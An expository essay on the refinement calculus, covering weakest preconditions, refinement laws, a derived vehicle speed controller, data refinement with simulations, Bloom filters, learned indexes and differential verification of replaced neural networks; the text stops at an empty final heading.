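# Refinement calculus and provably acceptable changes in program behaviour

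## What does it mean for one program to refine another?

The refinement calculus is a mathematical method for building programs from specifications and for changing existing programs. It is based on an order on programs, in which one program refines another if it satisfies every guarantee that the other satisfies, from every starting state. The new program may run faster and may also produce different results, as long as every guarantee still holds.

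Ralph-Johan Back worked out the calculus in his 1978 doctoral thesis. Programmers who followed Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth were already developing programs by "stepwise refinement": they wrote a rough version with unfinished parts, then replaced the parts one by one until the program could run. But they had no definition of a correct step. Back looked for the weakest test that would keep the method sound, because requiring identical input and output before and after a step is "clearly too restrictive in many cases", as he wrote in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (1980). A revised version of the thesis appeared as a book, *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980), but few researchers took up the calculus at first. According to the history in Back and von Wright's *Refinement Calculus* (1997), interest revived around 1987 and 1988, when two others published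 their own versions: Morris, in *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus* (1987), and Carroll Morgan, in "The specification statement" (1988), which opens the collection *On the Refinement Calculus* (1988), by Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner. Feng and Zhou's *Refinement orders for quantum programs* (2025) still starts from a definition credited to Back.

### States and conditions

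A program's state is the values of all its variables at one moment. For example, suppose a controller that picks a vehicle's speed has two variables, d for the free distance ahead in metres and v for the speed in metres per second. One possible state is d = 40, v = 12. Running a program takes a starting state to a final state, if the program finishes.

A condition such as v ≤ 20 is true in some states and false in others. A precondition is a condition on the starting state, and a postcondition is a condition on the final one.

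Suppose the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop, so it can stop within the free distance exactly when v² ≤ 2·5·d, that is, v² ≤ 10d. With 40 metres free, any speed up to 20 m/s is acceptable. (Reaction time and wet roads are left out to keep the arithmetic short.)

### Weakest preconditions

The weakest precondition of a program S for a postcondition q, usually written wp.S.q, is the set of starting states from which S is certain to finish with q true. It is "weakest" because it includes every such state. Dijkstra (1975) named it in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*.

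The weakest precondition of the assignment v := 18 for a postcondition q is q with every v replaced by 18. The stopping condition v² ≤ 10d becomes 324 ≤ 10d, or d ≥ 32.4, so a controller that always sets the speed to 18 m/s is safe exactly when it starts with at least 32.4 metres free. For v := 10 the weakest precondition is d ≥ 10, and for v := 0 it is d ≥ 0.

The word "certain" covers termination too, so a program's weakest precondition excludes any state from which the program might run forever. The calculus normally uses this reading, called total correctness. Back also examined a weaker one, partial correctness, which requires only that the result be right if the program finishes. Under partial correctness, a controller that hangs and never sets a speed satisfies every specification. Back proved that, for programs without choices, this reading exactly reverses the refinement order.

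### Choices that someone else makes

Dijkstra allowed programs to leave some choices open. His small example sets m to the larger of x and y, with one branch for x ≥ y and another for y ≥ x, so either branch may run when x and y are equal. He admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before he took such programs seriously.

The calculus treats a choice of this kind as demonic, meaning that someone else makes it and a guarantee must hold whichever option is taken. In symbols, with ⊓ for the choice,

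wp.(S ⊓ T).q = wp.S.q ∧ wp.T.q

where ∧ means "and". If the controller is v := 10 ⊓ v := 18, we can count on v ≤ 20 but not on v ≤ 15. The "demon" need not be hostile. Back and von Wright point out that the choice may depend on information hidden inside another component, so that behaviour which is in fact fully determined looks arbitrary from outside. (The calculus also has angelic choice, made on our side, for which one good option is enough.)

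### Specifications as programs

Morgan wrote specifications in the same language as programs. His specification statement has the form

w : [pre, post]

and it means: starting from a state where pre holds, finish in a state where post holds, changing no variables except those listed in w. A computer may have no way to run such a statement, but it has a weakest precondition like any other program:

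wp.(w : [pre, post]).q = pre ∧ (∀w · post ⇒ q)

Here ∀w means "for every value of w" and ⇒ means "implies". The starting state must satisfy pre, and every outcome that post allows must satisfy q. Morgan marks a variable's starting value with a subscript zero. If post refers to v₀, one replaces v₀ with v after working out the part in brackets. For instance, v : [true, v ≤ v₀] requires a final speed no higher than the starting one.

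The stopping rule for a vehicle with 40 metres free is then

Stop = v : [d = 40, 0 ≤ v ∧ v² ≤ 10d]

By the formula, the weakest precondition of Stop for the postcondition v ≤ 20 is d = 40, since every allowed speed is at most 20. For v ≤ 15, no state satisfies the weakest precondition, because Stop allows a speed of 18.

The v in front of the bracket matters because it prevents the program from changing d, the stored distance. If the list were v, d, a program could set v to 30 and overwrite d with 90. The postcondition would hold, since 900 ≤ 900, but the vehicle would still have only 40 metres of road.

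### Refinement

The definition now takes one line. Program T refines program S, written S ⊑ T, when for every postcondition q

wp.S.q ⇒ wp.T.q

Program T refines program S if, from every starting state where S is certain to achieve a given result, T is certain to achieve it too. Back started from a different definition, that T refines S if T satisfies every specification S satisfies, and proved the two equivalent. He also proved a third form, which is often the easiest to picture. From any starting state where S is certain to finish, T is also certain to finish, and every outcome T can produce is one S could have produced.

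The first form implies the third. Suppose S is certain to finish from a given starting state, and let q be the condition "the final state is one of those S can reach from here". S is certain to achieve q, so T must be too, which means that T finishes in one of the states S can reach. Conversely, if all of T's outcomes are among S's, then whatever is true of all of S's outcomes is true of T's.

Three simple controllers, v := 0, v := 10 and v := 18, each refine Stop. If wp.Stop.q holds, then d = 40 and q is true for every acceptable speed. Since 10 is an acceptable speed, q is true after v := 10, and the same argument works for 0 and 18. The three programs behave differently on the road, and v := 0 never moves at all, but all three are correct implementations under the calculus. Morgan compared this to solving an equation. The equation x² − x − 1 = 0 has two solutions, and a program that sets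 x to either one refines the specification "make x a solution".

However, none of the three controllers refines another. For example, v := 18 guarantees the postcondition v = 18, but v := 10 does not. Back observed that refinement allows hardly any change to programs without choices, because wherever the old program finishes, the new one must finish in the same state. Even replacing 18 m/s with a standstill is not a refinement, although it is safer under the stopping rule. Refinement preserves everything the old program guaranteed, including things nobody asked for. Whether a change is acceptable therefore depends on what the new program is compared with. Changing 18 to 10 is a violation relative to the old code but acceptable relative to Stop, which explicitly allows different speeds.

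### Two ways to refine

*Refinement*, an introductory overview by Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, sets out the two ordinary ways to refine a specification. The laws for turning a specification into running code come later.

The first is to accept more starting states, by weakening the precondition. Replacing d = 40 by d ≥ 0 in Stop gives

v : [d ≥ 0, 0 ≤ v ∧ v² ≤ 10d]

which does everything Stop does at 40 metres and also covers every other distance. Their own example is an operation that adds an element to a set and requires that the element not be there yet. The refined version also copes with an element that is already present, by leaving the set alone and returning the message "AlreadyMember".

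This is allowed because a specification guarantees nothing outside its precondition. Dijkstra's phrase for those starting states was "we don't care". The same rule also allows unsafe controllers. The controller v := 10 needs 10 metres to stop, but it refines Stop even when only 5 metres are free, because Stop's precondition excludes that distance. It does not refine the wider version of Stop, which allows only about 7 m/s at 5 metres. A controller that sets v to the square root of 10d refines both.

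The second way is to allow fewer outcomes, by strengthening the postcondition. The specification

v : [d = 40, 0 ≤ v ≤ 15]

refines Stop, because a speed of at most 15 gives v² ≤ 225, well under 400. One may use the precondition in this reasoning; at 10 metres the same step would be wrong. The step also gives something up. Both v := 0 and v := 10 refine the narrower specification, but v := 18 no longer does, and a developer who later wants the higher speed has to go back to Stop.

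Both kinds of change can happen at once, as in an example of Morgan's. Program P halves x if 2 divides it, or divides x by 3 if 3 divides it, with a free choice when both do. Program Q halves x if it is even and otherwise divides it by 3, dropping any remainder. Starting from 6, P may end with 3 or 2 and Q always ends with 3. Starting from 7, P fails and Q ends with 2. Q refines P by removing both the free choice and the failure.

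The second way can go too far and remove every allowed outcome. The specification v : [d = 40, v ≥ 25 ∧ v² ≤ 10d] requires a speed that is at least 25 and at most 20. By Morgan's formula it guarantees every postcondition when d = 40, since "every allowed outcome satisfies q" is trivially true when there are no allowed outcomes. So it refines Stop, but no program can carry it out. Morgan called statements like this miracles. Dijkstra had ruled them out by law, and Back's original calculus did not have them, but Morgan kept them because they simplify derivations, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic. Catching them takes a check separate from refinement, that at least one acceptable outcome exists for every starting state in the precondition.

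### Equivalence, and what compilers do

Two programs are equivalent when each refines the other, so that they give exactly the same guarantees. Equivalent programs can still differ in ways the conditions do not cover. Back's worked example computes X to the power Y in two ways, first by repeatedly multiplying by X and then by repeated squaring. For Y = 1000, the first version needs 1000 multiplications and the second needs 15. The calculus does not distinguish them, because they give the same answer and running time is not part of the state.

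An optimising compiler, which translates source code into faster machine code, normally aims to make this kind of change. The strictest requirement would be that source and compiled code have exactly the same observable behaviours. Leroy found this too strong to use in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and a compiler picks one order. A compiler may also delete a division whose result is never used, which removes the crash that a division by zero would have caused. These are the same two ways of refining, since the first leaves fewer outcomes and the second adds starting states from which the program doesn't crash. Leroy's compiler works on a version of C with such choices already settled, so his relaxed requirement is that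 the compiled code keep the source program's one behaviour, unless that behaviour is an error.

Developers of LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind many programming languages, also check optimisations by refinement, because LLVM programs can contain undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, for which the rules permit any result. Where the original code returns a well-defined value, the optimised code must return the same value. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that without undefined behaviour, refinement reduces to equivalence.

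A compiler that changed v := 18 to v := 10 would therefore have a bug, even if the lower speed were sensible. But a developer working from Stop could make the same change and prove it correct.

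## How is a change of behaviour proved acceptable?

A developer could prove that v := 10 refines the stopping rule by using the definition of refinement and reasoning about every postcondition, but this is hard for anything longer than one line. Morgan and colleagues instead used weakest preconditions to prove general laws, which developers can then look up as engineers look up integrals in a table. Under each law, one program refines another provided some condition holds, so the developer has to prove only that condition. Morgan calls this condition the proviso in *Programming from Specifications*, a textbook that teaches programming by such laws.

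### The laws

One law strengthens the postcondition, where pre describes the starting values:

w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post′]  provided pre ∧ post′ ⇒ post

Another weakens the precondition:

w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre′, post]  provided pre ⇒ pre′

The assignment law turns a specification into something a computer can run. Here post[w\E] means post with E written in place of w:

w : [pre, post] ⊑ w := E  provided pre ⇒ post[w\E]

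For v := 10 and the stopping rule at 40 metres, the proviso is 100 ≤ 400. If post mentions a starting value such as v₀, it becomes v in the proviso, because the assignment has not run yet. The law holds for the same reason that v := 10 refines Stop. The proviso ensures that E is one of the values that post allows, so whatever is true of all those values is true of E.

The sequence law splits a task in two, with a semicolon for "and then":

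w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, mid] ; w : [mid, post]

The developer may choose any condition mid, but neither mid nor post may mention starting values. In Morgan's example of what goes wrong otherwise, a program must raise v by one, written v : [true, v = v₀ + 1], and someone picks v = 0 as mid. The part after the semicolon becomes v : [v = 0, v = v₀ + 1], which v := 1 satisfies. The whole "refinement" is then v := 0 ; v := 1, which sets the speed to 1 whatever it was before. The error arises because v₀ in the second part means the speed when that part begins, rather than the speed at the start of the program.

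A poor choice of mid that keeps to this restriction does no such damage. If a developer insists that the controller at 40 metres must finish with v := 25, the part before the assignment has to achieve 625 ≤ 10d while changing only v, which makes it a miracle. Morgan writes that miracles "lose time, but not human life". The laws do not check for them at each step, because a miracle never becomes a running program.

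The loop law needs the most explanation:

w : [inv, inv ∧ ¬G] ⊑ while G do w : [inv ∧ G, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < V₀]

The loop repeats while the test G is true, and ¬G means that G is false. The invariant, inv, is a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every round. When the loop stops, inv is still true and G is false, as the left-hand side requires. The variant, V, is a whole-number expression that every round must lower without taking it below zero, and V₀ is its value at the start of the round. Neither inv nor G may refer to starting values.

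The variant ensures that the loop stops. Morgan shows that a law with only an invariant would accept "while true do skip", which runs for ever, as a refinement of the miracle w : [true, false]. The law would accept it because skip does nothing and so keeps the invariant "true" true.

### A derivation in full

Write s for 10d, so that 40 metres of free road gives s = 400, and let v and s be whole numbers from 0 upwards. The stopping rule at 40 metres is then v : [s = 400, v² ≤ s]. Weakening its precondition to "true" gives a rule for every distance:

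S = v : [true, v² ≤ s]

A vehicle that stands still obeys S. To get the highest speed the rule allows, we strengthen the postcondition so that the next whole number up would be too fast:

L = v : [true, v² ≤ s ∧ s < (v + 1)²]

The proviso holds because the new postcondition contains the old one. For each s, the only v that satisfies L is the largest whole number whose square is at most s. Morgan's case study of the same problem starts from the square root of s rounded down, which a client can easily understand. He then rewrites it in the form of L because his programming language has neither roots nor rounding.

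The postcondition of L already has the shape that the loop law needs. The part v² ≤ s can serve as the invariant, and s < (v + 1)² is the negation of the test (v + 1)² ≤ s. The invariant must be true before the loop starts, so we apply the sequence law with v² ≤ s as mid:

v : [true, v² ≤ s] ; v : [v² ≤ s, v² ≤ s ∧ s < (v + 1)²]

The part before the semicolon is S again, and v := 0 is enough for it, with proviso 0 ≤ s. The part after the semicolon becomes a loop. Taking s − v as the variant, the loop law gives

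while (v + 1)² ≤ s do v : [v² ≤ s ∧ (v + 1)² ≤ s, v² ≤ s ∧ 0 ≤ s − v < s − v₀]

The obvious body is v := v + 1. Its proviso has three parts, each with v + 1 written for v:

- (v + 1)² ≤ s, which is the loop's own test.
- s − (v + 1) < s − v, which is arithmetic.
- 0 ≤ s − (v + 1), which holds because v + 1 is at most (v + 1)², and the test puts that at or below s.

The finished program is

P = v := 0 ; while (v + 1)² ≤ s do v := v + 1

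With s = 400, the speed v rises from 0 in steps of 1. At v = 19 the test 20² ≤ 400 is true, so v becomes 20. The next test, 21² = 441 ≤ 400, is false, and the loop stops after 20 rounds. The variant has dropped only from 400 to 380, so it was a very loose limit on the number of rounds, but the law requires only that some limit exist. With s = 399 the program stops at 19.

Suppose the programmer had typed < instead of ≤ in the test. At s = 400 the loop would stop at v = 19. The mistake shows up in the derivation, because the negation of (v + 1)² < s is s ≤ (v + 1)², which does not imply the condition s < (v + 1)² that L requires. However, 19 m/s is a safe speed at 40 metres, and the mistyped program still refines S.

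Counting up is slow when s is large. Morgan mentions it as an option but develops a faster program that keeps an upper limit q as well as v. The invariant is v² ≤ s < q². Each round tests the number halfway between v and q and moves one of them there, until q = v + 1. Starting from v = 0 and q = 401, this reaches 20 in nine rounds. Both programs refine L, which allows only one result for each s, so they are equivalent as far as v is concerned.

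### Refining a part refines the whole

Monotonicity is why the derivation could replace part of a sequence, and then the body of a loop, without rechecking the rest of the program. Let C[A] be a larger program that contains A, and C[B] the same program with B in place of A. Monotonicity means that if A ⊑ B then C[A] ⊑ C[B], whatever the rest of the program is.

For a sequence the proof is short. A sequence achieves q when its first program is certain to reach a state from which its second is certain to achieve q, so

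wp.(A ; B).q = wp.A.(wp.B.q)

If A′ refines A, then A′ guarantees every condition that A guarantees, including wp.B.q, so A′ ; B guarantees q wherever A ; B does. If instead B′ refines B, then wp.B′.q includes every state in wp.B.q, so wherever A is certain to end in a state in wp.B.q, it is also certain to end in one in wp.B′.q. A similar argument works for each branch of an "if" and each round of a loop. Morgan and colleagues prove the general result by induction on how programs are built from these pieces. Back had already identified this property, monotonicity, as what makes replacing parts sound, and called the practice selective refinement. Back and von Wright make monotonicity a basic property of all their statements for the same reason. Scores are not monotonic in this sense, as the example of average accuracy will show.

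As an example, let a larger program work out how much road the vehicle has left after braking:

s := 10·d ; S ; m := d − v²/10

Here m is the margin in metres. S changes only v and ensures v² ≤ s, so m ≥ 0. This proof stays valid whichever refinement of S goes in the middle. For example, at 40 metres P leaves a margin of 0, the mistyped loop leaves 3.9 and v := 0 leaves all 40.

### Why the old program is the wrong reference

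Suppose P is running in vehicles and a developer wants to replace it with P′. The natural test is whether P ⊑ P′, but for a program like P this test permits no change of behaviour. Morgan and colleagues explain why refinement is defined over every postcondition. The proof of any larger program containing P relies on some guarantee of P. If P′ gives all the same guarantees, the developer can swap it in without knowing which one the proof used.

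If P has no free choices and finishes from every starting state, then the only executable programs that refine it are equivalent to it. The proof uses the third form of the definition, by which a refinement of P finishes wherever P does, and only in states that P could have reached. From each starting state, P can reach exactly one final state. An executable refinement P′ must also reach some final state, so it reaches the same one. P and P′ therefore give the same result from every starting state, and each refines the other.

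Each assumption in the proof is necessary. If P could run forever from some state, P′ could do anything there. If P allowed several outcomes from a state, P′ could allow only some of them. If P′ did not have to be executable, a miracle would count as a refinement of P.

Back and von Wright prove that refinement is the weakest relation that preserves every correctness property, so a more tolerant comparison of P′ with P always gives up some guarantee of P. The developer has to know which guarantees may be dropped, and that information is in S. The acceptance rule is therefore S ⊑ P′, which does not involve the old program.

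Back's definition of refinement allows this rule. It is relative to a family of specifications, and P′ must satisfy every specification in the family that P satisfies. If the family contains all possible specifications, this is the strict test P ⊑ P′. A smaller family usually gives a looser relation, and Back considered it more realistic in some ways, since any actual specification language can express only some specifications. If the family contains only S, and P satisfies S, the test is whether P′ satisfies S.

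The table compares some candidate replacements for P.

| Proposed replacement for P | Speed at s = 400 | Speed at s = 399 | P ⊑ P′? | S ⊑ P′? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by halving | 20 | 19 | yes | yes |
| Count up, testing with < | 19 | 19 | no | yes |
| Count up, then cap at 15 | 15 | 15 | no | yes |
| v := 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Round the square root up | 20 | 20 | no | no |

Only the halving search passes when checked against P, and it behaves exactly as P does. Rounding up agrees with P at 40 metres, so a test drive at that distance would not reveal the fault. But at s = 399 it picks 20, whose square is 400, so the vehicle cannot stop in time. S covers every starting state, so failing at that one value of s is enough to reject rounding up.

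A team that wants to change behaviour later therefore has to keep S as well as the code. If S is lost, somebody has to decide again what the controller was for, because P alone does not determine S. P's results satisfy v² ≤ s, v ≤ s and "v is the largest whole number with v² ≤ s", so they do not show which condition S required. Back and von Wright list finding suitable pre- and postconditions for an existing program as a separate problem, sometimes known as reverse engineering. They stress "suitable" because trivial answers are always available.

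The team also checks every later version against S rather than against the version it replaces. To replace P′ with P″, it proves S ⊑ P″, so it can cap the speed at 15 one year and remove the cap the next. If each version had to refine the previous one, the team could never have added the cap, because P has no choices left to narrow.

### Callers who rely on more than S

One objection is that the people and programs that use P interact with P, not S. According to Hyrum's law, once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its contract promises. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, points out that users can thereby force a maintainer to keep behaviour that the maintainer never wanted to support, and that this also happens outside software.

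In terms of the calculus, the family of specifications that somebody relies on keeps growing. If it grows until it fixes the outcome for every starting state, preserving the whole family is equivalent to passing the strict test P ⊑ P′, and by the proof above no behaviour can change. So if Hyrum's law held without exception, every change of behaviour that the acceptance rule approved would break something for somebody.

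Suppose another team adds a display of the time needed to cover the free distance:

s := 10·d ; S ; t := d/v

With P in the gap, this works whenever there is at least a metre of road, and shows 2 seconds at 40 metres. Replacing P with v := 0, which refines S, makes the display fail on a division by zero. Monotonicity still holds, but it preserves only what one can prove about the program with S in the gap. One cannot prove there that v is nonzero, so the display team had relied on P.

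There are two ways to repair this. One is to write the reliance into the specification:

S₁ = v : [true, v² ≤ s ∧ (s ≥ 1 ⇒ v ≥ 1)]

S₁ refines S by strengthening the postcondition, so every caller that relied only on S is still safe, and P already satisfies S₁. But v := 0 is no longer acceptable, and neither is the loop mistyped with <, which never leaves 0 when s = 1. Strengthening the postcondition for the display's sake therefore rules out a controller that keeps the vehicle still, which its makers might want if a sensor fails. The better repair in this case is clearly to have the display show "stopped" when v is 0 and divide only otherwise, so that it no longer relies on v being nonzero.

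The reply to the objection, then, is that any behaviour callers rely on must either be written into S or no longer be relied on. I find this convincing as a rule about responsibility, but it works only when somebody knows what callers rely on. If the callers are known, the developer can prove each one again before the swap, with S in place of the program, and will find the division by v at once. If they are unknown, the maintainer usually learns of problems from complaints, which according to Feathers tend to arrive quickly. That may be acceptable for the layout of a web page, but with a vehicle the maintainer could learn of the problem from an accident. A proof of S ⊑ P′ covers only the callers whose own proofs use S.

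A maintainer can make callers less likely to rely on undocumented behaviour. Back and von Wright regard information hiding, which means disclosing as little as possible about how a component behaves, as a way to keep options open for later changes. A maintainer can also use the freedom in S from the beginning. Morgan and colleagues note that where a specification allows several results, an implementation may return different ones on different runs. A controller that sometimes chose 19 at 40 metres would soon have exposed any caller that needed exactly 20. P gives 20 every time, so such a caller could go unnoticed for years.

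## Can a component's internal data be replaced, even by a learned model?

Engineers who improve a component often change its internal data as well as the steps it takes. They may replace a long list with a single number, or a table with a trained model. The laws for specifications and code do not cover this directly, because the old and new versions have different variables. Data refinement does cover it, and allows any change to the internal data as long as users of the component can observe nothing that the specification forbids.

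### Linking the old data to the new

Suppose the controller collects several distance readings before each decision. Its specification keeps all of them in a set D:

- start: D := {200}, where 200 metres is the range of the sensor
- report x: add x to D
- finish: v : [true, 0 ≤ v ∧ v² ≤ 10·min D], where min D is the smallest reading

A developer wants to keep a single number m instead:

- start: m := 200
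- report x: round x down to a multiple of 5, and set m to the result if that is smaller than m
- finish: set v to the largest whole number with v² ≤ 10m

He, Hoare and Sanders, in *Data Refinement Refined* (1986), describe components in this way, with an initialisation, a family of operations and a finalisation that hands a result back to the user. The new component refines the old one if every program that uses the new one gives only results that it could have given with the old one. There are infinitely many such programs, since users can call the operations in any order and number. So the developer chooses an abstraction relation R, which links the old internal states to the new ones, and proves three facts about single steps. Below, a prime marks the new component's steps, and ⊆ means that the right side could have produced everything the left side can:

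start′ ⊆ start ; R

R ; report′ ⊆ report ; R

R ; finish′ ⊆ finish

A relation that passes is a forward simulation. Under such a relation, every starting state of the new component matches a starting state of the old one. If two states match and the new component takes a step, the old one can take a step so that their new states match. From matching states, the new component gives only results that the old one could have given.

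For the controller, let R be the relation m ≤ min D. R holds at the start because both sides are 200. After a report x, the new m is at most the old m and at most x, so it is at most every reading in D. At the finish, v² ≤ 10m ≤ 10·min D, which the specification allows. With readings of 62, 38 and 51 metres, m goes from 200 to 60 to 35 and stays there, and the controller picks 18 m/s. The specification would also allow 19 m/s, which a controller that kept the exact minimum of 38 could have picked.

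The three facts are enough because R can move through any program from left to right:

start′ ; report′ ; finish′ ⊆ start ; R ; report′ ; finish′ ⊆ start ; report ; R ; finish′ ⊆ start ; report ; finish

Each extra report adds one more step of the same kind. If the developer had kept only the latest reading, the second fact would have failed. After readings of 38 and then 51, m would be 51, which is larger than min D, and the controller could pick 22 m/s with 38 metres free.

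Tony Hoare's original 1972 method used a function that computed the old data from the new, together with a separate invariant. He and colleagues merged the two into one relation, which need not be a function. This matters here because no function can recover the three readings from m = 35. In *Using Z*, a textbook on the specification notation Z, Woodcock and Davies give a similar example, in which a program that averages numbers keeps only their sum and count. For operations with preconditions, they require the new operation to work in every state that matches one where the old operation works.

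### When the new component decides later

Forward simulation cannot prove every valid replacement correct. Woodcock and Davies compare two box offices that take bookings by telephone. At the Apollo, the clerk sets aside a particular ticket when the customer calls. At the Phoenix, the clerk only notes the booking and picks a ticket when the customer arrives. The customer cannot tell the difference, so each system refines the other.

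Forward simulation proves that the Apollo refines the Phoenix, but it cannot prove that the Phoenix refines the Apollo. Suppose seats 1 and 2 are left. After the call, the Phoenix's note matches two Apollo states, one with ticket 1 put aside and one with ticket 2 put aside, and the proof obligation must hold for both. It fails if the Apollo clerk has put ticket 1 aside and the Phoenix clerk then hands over ticket 2, because the Apollo has no matching step.

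Backward simulation uses a relation B from new states to old ones and reasons from the result back to the start:

start′ ; B ⊆ start

report′ ; B ⊆ B ; report

finish′ ⊆ B ; finish

Once the Phoenix customer holds ticket 2, the Apollo state that could have led there is the one with ticket 2 set aside, which the Apollo clerk could have reached when the customer called. In general, developers need backward simulation when the new component makes a free choice later than the old one did.

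He and colleagues proved that each kind of simulation is sufficient for refinement and that the two together are complete. If a new component refines an old one, some deterministic intermediate component links them, with a backward simulation from the old component to the intermediate one and a forward simulation from there to the new one. One can picture each intermediate state as a set of states that the old component might be in, so that "ticket 1 or ticket 2 is aside" becomes a single state. The theorem assumes that every operation has some outcome from every state. It guarantees only that the two relations exist, so the developer still has to find them.

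Morgan and colleagues link conditions rather than states. Their function rep turns a condition on the old data into one on the new data, and a new step P′ replaces P if

rep.(wp.P.q) ⇒ wp.P′.(rep.q)

for every condition q. They proved that this carries over to sequences, choices and recursion, so a developer can convert a program piece by piece and keep its structure. Linking conditions also removes the need for two methods. *A Single Complete Refinement Rule for Demonic Specifications* (2000) notes that relations between states always require two rules for completeness, whereas Gardiner and Morgan reached it with one, called cosimulation. Random choices need more care. Meinicke and Hayes (2006), in *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Action Systems and While-Loops*, found that the usual forward-simulation rule for action systems, which repeatedly choose one of several actions to run,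 fails for probabilistic ones, and they supplied a different rule.

### A filter that sometimes answers "yes" wrongly

Suppose the vehicle's map is divided into numbered cells, and the vehicle may not exceed 10 m/s in any cell in a set H of hazards. Before setting a speed, the controller asks whether its current cell c is in H. An exact answer h satisfies

Exact = h : [true, h = yes ⇔ c ∈ H]

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, saves memory by storing H as a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn a cell number into a position in the row. To add a cell, the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1. To answer a query, it checks those bits and returns "yes" if they are all 1. Other cells may have set them, so the filter sometimes returns "yes" for a cell that nobody added. It therefore does not refine Exact, which allows only one answer for each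 cell. But it does refine

OneSided = h : [true, c ∈ H ⇒ h = yes]

The abstraction relation is "for every cell in H, all of its bits are 1". It holds at the start because H is empty. Adding a cell sets its bits and clears none, so the relation still holds. A query for a cell in H returns "yes" because all of the cell's bits are 1. Removing a cell by clearing its bits could break the relation, because a cell still in H might share one of them.

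With 10 bits per cell and 7 hash functions, the filter wrongly returns "yes" for about 0.8% of the cells outside H. For a million hazards it needs 1.25 megabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for a list of 64-bit cell numbers. OneSided does not limit the error rate, so a filter that always answers "yes" also refines it. A specification that limits the rate would have to include probabilities.

Whether OneSided is good enough depends on the caller. A wrong "yes" makes the vehicle slow down unnecessarily, which both the hazard limit and the stopping rule allow. OneSided rules out a wrong "no", which could send the vehicle through a hazard at 20 m/s. If a caller needs exact answers, the developer can check every "yes" against the full list. The filter and the list together refine Exact, and most queries never reach the list.

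### A learned model inside an exact search

The full list can itself contain a learned model. Woodcock and Davies refine a set of words into a sorted list. A program can search such a list by halving the remaining range with each entry it looks at, called a probe. Searching a sorted list of a million cell numbers this way takes at most 20 probes.

In 2018 Kraska and colleagues proposed learned indexes, in which a model predicts the position p(c) of a key c in a list. After training, the program runs the model on every key in the list and records the largest error, E. To look up c, it searches only the positions from p(c) − E to p(c) + E. If E is 128, a binary search of those 257 entries takes at most 9 probes.

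The abstraction relation has three parts. The list a contains exactly the cells in H, it is in ascending order, and

|p(a[i]) − i| ≤ E for every position i

If c is in the list, its position lies inside the search range and the search finds it, so a search that finds nothing shows that c is not in the list. The proof uses only the recorded error, so it holds whatever the model's weights are. A badly trained model might have an error of 500,000. The search could then cover the whole list and take 20 probes again, plus the time to run the model, but every answer would still be right. Engineers can therefore retrain the model every night and swap it in after measuring E again, without proving anything about what it has learned.

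The relation must hold after every operation. Inserting a key moves every later key by one position, so the insertion must raise E by one, or by more if the new key's own error exceeds E + 1. The program must also compute p at lookup exactly as it did when it recorded E, because a chip that rounds differently could shift a prediction out of range.

A caller may also ask for the position where a missing key would go, for example to list all hazards beyond a certain cell. The recorded error covers only stored keys, so the proof fails unless the developer knows more about the model. Knowing that p never decreases as the key grows is enough, because the prediction for a missing key then lies between the predictions for its two neighbours, so the right position is at most E + 1 away.

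### When one neural network replaces another

In a learned index, an exact search corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose instead that a neural network picks the speed itself. Engineers often replace such networks by pruning them (removing nodes or connections), quantising them (storing the weights with fewer bits) or retraining them on new data. The weights are the network's internal data, but no natural abstraction relation links the old weights to the new ones. Even swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's function.

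Proofs therefore compare outputs for the same input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, point out that nobody has more than partly solved the problem of specifying what a network should do, and that it is easier to take the old network as the reference. In the notation of the calculus, if f is the old network and X a region of inputs, the new network must refine

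y : [x ∈ X, |y − f(x)| < ε]

Researchers call this ε-equivalence, although it is looser than equivalence in refinement calculus. After three replacements, each within ε of the one before, the outputs may differ from the original's by almost 3ε, so each new network needs to be compared with the original.

Suppose the old network has one weight and sets v = 0.5·d for distances d up to 40 metres. It obeys the stopping rule, because 0.25d² ≤ 10d whenever d ≤ 40. Retraining changes the weight to 0.51. A tool that computes each network's output range separately finds 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.4, so it can show only that the outputs differ by at most 20.4. Differential verification subtracts the weights first, which gives a difference of 0.01·d, or at most 0.4.

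For networks with many layers, tools limit the difference between the two networks one layer at a time. Both networks get the same input, so the difference starts at zero. The tool then computes a new limit at each layer, much as a forward simulation keeps two states matched step by step. Many nodes output zero for negative inputs, and where the tool cannot tell whether a node's input is negative, it has to use a looser limit. If the final limit is too loose, the tool splits the input region in half and tries again. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the extreme case of two copies of one network. The differential method proves that their difference is exactly zero, while separate calculations for each copy accumulate errors.

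However, a small difference does not guarantee safety. At 40 metres the retrained network outputs 20.4 m/s, whose square is 416, so the vehicle cannot stop in time. The old network had no safety margin at that distance. If it had used 0.48·d, any replacement within 0.4 m/s of that speed would satisfy the stopping rule at every distance from 1 to 40 metres.

Networks that choose between categories need a similar margin, because a tiny difference can change the category when two outputs are nearly tied. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives the size of this margin for a pruned network whose outputs each differ from the original's by at most τ. If the highest output in one network exceeds every other output by more than 2τ, both networks choose the same category, because the highest output can fall by at most τ and any other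 can rise by at most τ.

Teuber and colleagues build such a margin into the property they prove. They require the new network to choose the same category as the old one only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is e raised to the winning output, divided by the sum of e raised to each output. A confidence of δ implies that the winner leads every rival by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. Requiring the same category for every input in a region (Top-1 equivalence) usually fails on large regions, because pruning always changes some answers. Differential verification does not help with Top-1 equivalence either, because the old network's lead may be close to zero. The confidence-based property relies on the old network's confidence, so where the old network was confidently wrong, the new one must give the same wrong answer.

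### How far the proofs reach

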